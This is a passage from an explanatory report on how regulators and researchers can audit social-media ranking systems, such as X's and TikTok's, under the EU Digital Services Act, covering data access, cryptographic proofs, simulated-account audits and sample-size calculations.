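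X has a poor record on a much simpler kind of access. Article 40(12) lets eligible researchers study data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts, without going through a regulator. Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, the first fine under the Act. One breach was that X's terms prohibited researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping (using software to copy web pages), and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way.

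On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve researchers' access to its data. X will process applications faster, provide the data free of charge and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Board for Digital Services had found the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit meant to check it, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has six months to carry out the plan, which puts the deadline more than a year after the non-compliance decision.

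For a harm score, public data would help most with the measurement claim. Researchers could collect posts in each EU language, have people label them, and look for the rare posts that support undemocratic practices. But they could compare these labels with X's scores only if X provided the scores, and they could learn little about λ from the number of likes on a post.

### The argument over access to internals

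An auditor with black-box access can only send a system inputs and observe its outputs. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that access to the model's weights and internal calculations lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently and explain them better, and that training data, code, documentation and internal test results help the auditor know where to look. The paper is about AI systems generally, but its argument applies well to feeds, where an outsider often lacks even proper black-box access because X chooses the candidates and predicts E separately for each user.

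Rare exceptions can be easier to find by inspecting a system than by testing it. Suppose a million accounts post about politics, and the platform exempts ten of them, all belonging to politicians, from its harm score. An auditor who tested the score on posts from 10,000 of these accounts, chosen at random, would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. An auditor who suspected favouritism would test famous politicians first, but would still have to guess which ones. If the exemption were a list in a settings file, an inspector could find it in minutes.

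Access to internals can also be unnecessary. According to officials, the Commission largely did not need it to test TikTok's feed for repetition. The code would have been a distraction if it had shown a well-designed measure that made no difference to users. Internals matter most when regulators need to check a platform's claim about its method, such as a stated λ, or find out why a measure failed.

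Some of the platforms' reasons for secrecy are stronger than others. Privacy is a good reason not to publish training data, which records what individual people read and liked. It may also justify withholding model weights, since a model can memorise parts of its training data. Security is a good reason to delay publishing code until engineers have fixed flaws that attackers could exploit, a risk some security researchers raised about Musk's plan. Manipulation is a reasonable concern for the cut-offs in spam filters and the model behind a harm score.

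The same concern is less convincing for reaction weights. X published them in 2023, withheld them in January 2026 for security reasons and published them again in August. Its engineers may have had to make the system harder to manipulate before republishing them, but other platforms will now find it difficult to argue that such settings must always stay secret.

These are mainly arguments against publication. They are much weaker against a confidential inspection by the Commission, whose staff and experts must protect trade secrets, or by the statutory auditor, who also has a right of access. A leak is possible, and a platform can reasonably insist that inspectors work on the platform's computers. But if a company refused to let officials examine its harm score because spammers might exploit it, the officials would have to accept the deployment claim on trust.

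### Proving a ranking without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way for a platform to prove that it used a particular model without showing it to anyone. The method is called a zero-knowledge proof, and for a feed with a harm score it would work as follows:

1. **Commit.** The platform publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model weights, λ and the other settings. Nobody can recover the model from the string, and the platform cannot later substitute another model that matches it.
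2. **Rank.** The platform serves a feed and records the candidates, the information used to score them and the resulting order. It publishes a commitment to this record too.
3. **Prove.** For a feed that a checker selects, the platform computes a proof that the committed model, applied to the committed record, gives exactly that order.
4. **Verify.** The checker runs a short program on the proof and the two commitments. If the platform used another model or changed λ, it cannot, for practical purposes, produce a proof that passes.

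In the earlier example with posts A and B, a platform that had committed to λ = 0.5 could produce a valid proof only for a feed with B first, because the formula gives A 0.525 and B 0.669.

The main obstacle is computing time. Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built *ZKML* (2024), a system that can produce such proofs for realistic models. In one test, on Twitter's published ranking model, a proof took roughly six minutes to compute and a small fraction of a second to check. Later methods are faster, but six minutes is a useful starting point. At that speed, proving the scores of all 1,500 candidates in one feed would take 150 hours of computing, so no platform could do this each time someone opened the app.

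Proving only a sample of feeds is much more realistic. If a platform secretly used a different ranking for 1% of its feeds, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 150 hours per feed and an assumed $5 per hour, proofs for 300 feeds would cost about $225,000, which a VLOP could afford. Proofs for a larger model would cost more. The checker must choose the feeds after the platform has committed to its records, because otherwise the platform could use the honest ranking only for feeds it expected to prove.

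Even with a valid proof, the platform could cheat by removing posts before they reached the ranker or by recording false information about a user. The user's device could confirm that the order in the proof matched the order on the screen, but not that the list of candidate posts was complete. An inspector would still have to examine how X gathers and filters posts.

A proof also does not test the measurement claim or the effect claim. A model that gave every post by one party the maximum harm score would pass, as long as the platform had committed to that model. Auditors would therefore still need the labelled posts and the holdout.

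Because the Commission can already demand access, it could get much of the benefit from the first two steps alone. X could publish a commitment to its model and settings every day with almost no effort, and another to a sample of its feed records. If officials later inspected the system under Article 72, they could confirm that X had given them the model and records it had committed to at the time, and then recompute the rankings themselves. The full proof would be more valuable to researchers and the public, who have no right to see the model and would otherwise have to trust the inspectors.

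## Tests with simulated accounts

Researchers, journalists and campaigners cannot order X to open its systems, so most behavioural audits use sock puppets, which are accounts with invented identities. The auditor's software runs these accounts and saves the posts the platform shows them.

The platform neither chooses nor pays the auditor. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call this a third-party audit. They call an audit by a firm under contract to the company a second-party audit, a category that would include the statutory audits by EY and KPMG. A behavioural auditor can also check what a company says about its own system. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos it showed them, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos".

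### From a question to a comparison

For a harm score that a platform launches before a Portuguese election, the kind of test that Solarova and colleagues recommend might look like this:

1. **Define the phenomenon.** The auditor decides to measure the share of hostile political posts among the first 50 in each feed, and writes down what counts as hostile.
2. **Build user profiles.** Each account gets an age, a place and a political leaning, such as a 45-year-old in Porto who supports the governing party.
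3. **Script the actions.** The software follows certain politicians, likes posts that suit the profile and opens the app at set times.
4. **Record the feeds.** It saves each post with its position and the time.
5. **Label the posts.** People or a language model apply the written definition.
6. **Compare.** The auditor compares groups of accounts, or feeds from before and after the launch.

Solarova and colleagues give the example of testing whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, which the DSA prohibits. The test uses two sets of accounts with the same interests, one with ages from 14 to 17 and the other from 18 to 25. Each account uses the app for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor counts the advertisements that match the account's interests. If the younger accounts do not receive significantly fewer of these, the auditor concludes that the platform profiles minors.

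It is a mistake to find against a platform because a test shows no significant difference. A small audit will often miss a real difference, so an auditor with ten accounts would find against almost any platform. An auditor of a harm score could likewise mistake "no significant fall in hostile posts" for proof that the platform never switched the score on. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then use enough accounts to detect it.

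### Two audits of political feeds

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent audit of political content on TikTok. Their 2025 preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, describes the method. Each week from late April to early November 2024, the team set up 21 new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, nine accounts played up to 400 videos from Democratic channels, nine played up to 400 from Republican channels, and three skipped this stage. For the next six days, all 21 played whatever the "For You" feed recommended. Three language models then labelled the videos' transcripts, and the team used the majority label.

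The 323 usable runs produced more than 280,000 recommendations. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of fixed scripts to run simulated accounts on X. They wrote 14 personas based on American census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. For each post, GPT-4o read the persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, alternating between X's algorithmic feed and its feed of followed accounts. The last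 column below shows the result of applying the reported changes to the shares in the followed-accounts feed.

| Type of post | Followed accounts | Change in algorithmic feed (95% interval) | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | 6.1% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | 18.5% |
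| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | 5.4% |

The averages hide a large difference between users. The algorithmic feed showed left-leaning personas 80% more toxic posts, with no significant change for right-leaning ones. A platform could therefore report a modest average increase while one side's supporters saw far more toxic posts.

Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location that an account displayed, while keeping its persona and instructions the same. This was a real experiment on the algorithm, because nothing else differed systematically between the groups, but each group had only 20 accounts. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. The researchers call these results exploratory and rely on joint tests, which found some response to the displayed details for every type of post.

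### What the feeds cannot settle

An outside auditor fills in the test profiles and so can randomise their ages, but not the harm score, which the platform applies to every account. If the platform kept a holdout of accounts ranked without the score, some test accounts might be in it, but the auditor would not know which.

Without that control, different ranking objectives can produce the same feed. In the earlier two-post example, B ranks above A when λ is 0.5, but also when λ is zero if the platform predicts less engagement for A.

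| | R for post A | R for post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, A's predicted engagement is 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.669 | B |
| λ = 0, A's predicted engagement is 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |

The second row could describe a platform that has no harm score but has retrained its engagement model on newer data. Adding accounts does not help, because the retrained model would rank hostile posts lower in all of their feeds. If A appears ahead of B, a stated λ of 0.5 could still be correct, provided A's predicted engagement was more than 0.34 higher than B's.

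In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), Prama, Bagchi and colleagues created two accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. They saved the first 35 posts of each feed every half hour for four weeks in January 2025. Politicians from the far-right AfD wrote 15.2% of the politicians' posts but accounted for 37.9% of the politicians' appearances in the "For You" feed. For the Greens, the figures were 23.3% and 5.2%.

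AfD posts also drew more likes and reposts, so the researchers adjusted for public engagement figures. Posts from the AfD and two other parties still appeared more often than expected. But the researchers' statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared, and party accounted for about one percentage point of that. The rest of the variation could come from the text, the user's interests or X's own predictions. The researchers say they cannot characterise the party-related factors from public information.

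Ibrahim and colleagues also calculated from the TikTok data that a hidden measure of engagement could explain the skew only if the gap between the parties on that measure were 98 times the gap in likes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 98 times a small gap may not be very large. TikTok can also predict how long a particular person will watch a video, which public like counts do not reveal. In their own account of the project, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers say they cannot tell whether the skew was designed or emerged from how the system responds to what people post and watch.

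This uncertainty does not matter for duties where the feed itself is the evidence, as it was for repetition in the Commission's TikTok case.

### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose a platform says its harm score has cut the share of harmful posts from 10.6%, the share flagged in the 2024 experiment on X, to 8%. An auditor records one group of accounts before the change and a separate group after it. The numbers that follow are an illustration. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

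n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

posts, where p₁ is 0.106 and p₂ is 0.08. This gives about 1,950, but only if the posts are independent. Posts in one feed resemble each other, since an account that follows angry politicians will receive a lot of anger. If the auditor takes m posts from each account and the correlation within an account is ρ (rho), the number of posts must rise by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 posts per account and a ρ of 0.05, that factor is 3.45.

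| Posts per account | Posts needed per group | Accounts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,800 | 284 |
| 50 | 6,700 | 135 |
| 500 | 51,000 | 102 |

Recording ten times as many posts from each account reduces the number of accounts needed by only 33, and recording even more cannot reduce it below about 98. At the same correlation, two accounts could never provide as much information as 41 independent posts, however long they ran. The German audit is therefore good evidence about users who follow politicians from every party equally, but weak evidence about German users in general.

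Auditors also lose accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs and completed 323, losing the rest to internet failures, account closures and other problems. At that rate, an auditor would have to start 237 accounts in each group to finish with 135.

An auditor who wants to measure the harmful share of political posts only would need to record even more videos. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers set up a TikTok account that followed German parties and political media, but only about 9.7% of its feed was political. At that rate, collecting 6,700 political posts would mean recording about 69,000 videos.

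### Simulated people and imperfect labels

Simulated users don't behave like real ones. Morosini and colleagues' accounts saw an average of about 180 posts each in total over 24 days, while the real people in the 2024 experiment on X viewed 158 a day. GPT-4o's instructions also pushed it to respond to at least one post in every five. On TikTok, Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts were at most a week old, so they cannot show what the feed does to someone who has used it for years.

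Small choices in how simulated accounts are scripted can change an audit's result. In Ibrahim and colleagues' audit, watching partisan videos was enough to change the recommendations. But in a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), watching alone did not give accounts a meaningful political profile. The researchers added active searching to the training and checked each of their 25 accounts' recommendations before measuring anything. Without that check, an auditor might conclude that a feed treats all parties' supporters alike when the platform's system has not detected whom the accounts support.

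Such differences may be one reason why, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports, findings are hard to reproduce and do not stay valid for long. A platform may also recognise test accounts and treat them differently from real users.

Morosini and colleagues reply that their accounts do not have to copy real people faithfully, as long as they behave realistically enough to trigger personalisation and accounts with the same persona follow the same rules. If GPT-4o likes too many posts in both groups, the error largely cancels out when the auditor compares them. This is a good defence of comparisons between groups, such as "older accounts received more toxic posts" (if the data show that), but not of claims about levels, such as "Americans see 39% more toxic posts in the algorithmic feed".

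Auditors can also check simulated accounts against real people. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side. To get firmer data for its own tests, the European Commission issued a tender in August 2025, *User observations on usage of recommender systems*, offering €250,000 for surveys and observations of how a representative range of people use these systems. The tender's full title gives the purpose as scaling up experiments "through automated and agentic means". Observations of how long people watch and how often they press "like" would let auditors base their scripts on evidence instead of guesswork. Europe needs this data more than the United States does because, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), existing audits have concentrated on a few platforms, on English,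 and on Western countries, particularly the US.

The auditor's labels need as much scrutiny as the platform's harm score. Ibrahim and colleagues could label only videos with an English transcript, about 23% of the distinct videos recommended, though they found no significant partisan difference between these and a sample of the rest. Morosini and colleagues checked their labels for political and polarising content against human labels for 200 posts. If 14% of those posts were polarising, the check included about 28 such posts.

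Classification errors also make real changes harder to detect. Suppose the auditor's model catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A true fall from 10.6% to 8% would then look like a fall from about 13% to 11%. The auditor would need about 4,350 independent posts per group to detect it instead of 1,950, or 300 accounts instead of 135.

### Donated feeds and samples of posts

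An auditor can ask real users for their data instead of simulating them. EU residents have a right under the GDPR to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and they can pass it on to researchers. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study in which 347 TikTok users did so. Their records showed how often they pressed "like" and how much of each video they watched. A later analysis of the same data found that TikTok personalised between 30% and 50% of what it showed them, and that likes and follows had the most influence.

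Donated data can reveal heavy users whom an average hides, including people whose feeds are mostly hostile posts. But donors are volunteers, who may be more interested in politics or more suspicious of the platform than other users. The auditor also cannot control what donors did on the platform, so if supporters of one party see more abuse, the auditor cannot tell from the donated records whether the platform favours abuse or those people seek it out.

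Content sampling starts from the posts instead of the users. The auditor draws a random sample from the platform, perhaps through its interface for researchers, and lawyers sort the posts into three groups: illegal, lawful but against the platform's rules, and lawful and allowed. The sorting matters for a harm score because the case for demoting a post depends heavily on its group. If the lawyers examined the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in a sample and found 20 illegal and 80 against the rules, the platform would have to justify demoting the other 900 as a limit on lawful speech. The lawyers would need to repeat the sorting in each country, because what is illegal depends partly on national law.

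*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* points out that such samples describe what is on a platform but not how the algorithm behaves. A sample can contain thousands of hostile posts that almost nobody saw.

| Method | Best use for a harm score | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated accounts | Comparing feeds under controlled conditions | The users are artificial |
| Donated data | Measuring what real people saw | The auditor cannot vary anything, and donors select themselves |
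| Content sampling with legal analysis | Finding out what kind of speech the score demotes | It does not show who saw the posts |

The methods work better together. An auditor could use donated histories to script the simulated accounts, and a legal sample to check the labels on what those accounts receive.

### Switching the harm score off

The audit rules already allow a statutory auditor to demand access to a test environment, where the auditor can isolate the effect of a harm score. Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could run simulated accounts in such an environment before changing an algorithm, or that regulators could run a standard set of them. To test a harm score, the auditor would freeze the trained model, an account's history and the list of candidate posts, then request the feed twice, once with the score on and once with λ set to zero. Because only the score differs,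 any change in the order comes from it.

This separates the two explanations that the live feed could not.

| Post A's predicted engagement | First with λ = 0.5 | First with λ = 0 | Did the score change the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | B | A | Yes |
| 0.6 | B | B | No |

If the auditor can see each post's final R, they can also use the same test to calculate λ. Post A has a predicted engagement of 0.9, and switching the score on lowers its R from 0.9 to 0.525. Dividing this drop of 0.375 by A's harm score of 0.75 gives a λ of 0.5. For post B, dividing the drop of 0.03125 by its harm score of 0.0625 also gives 0.5. If the two results differed, the platform would be using a different formula or treating certain posts as exceptions.

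The test also needs far fewer accounts, because each one serves as its own comparison. An account that follows angry politicians follows them in both conditions, which removes most of the variation that raised the earlier sample from 1,950 posts to 6,700. The auditor could then run copies of the accounts for several weeks, half with the score and half without, to see whether the gap grows as the copies follow different people. The copies would still receive posts by authors who wrote for the live feed, and the test can't measure whether real users would feel warmer towards the other party.

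Setting λ to zero removes only the penalty that λ controls. If engineers had built a second penalty into the training of the engagement model, it would affect both feeds, so comparing them would not reveal it. The auditor would also have to confirm that the test environment matches the live system, for example by using it to recompute real feeds from the platform's logs.
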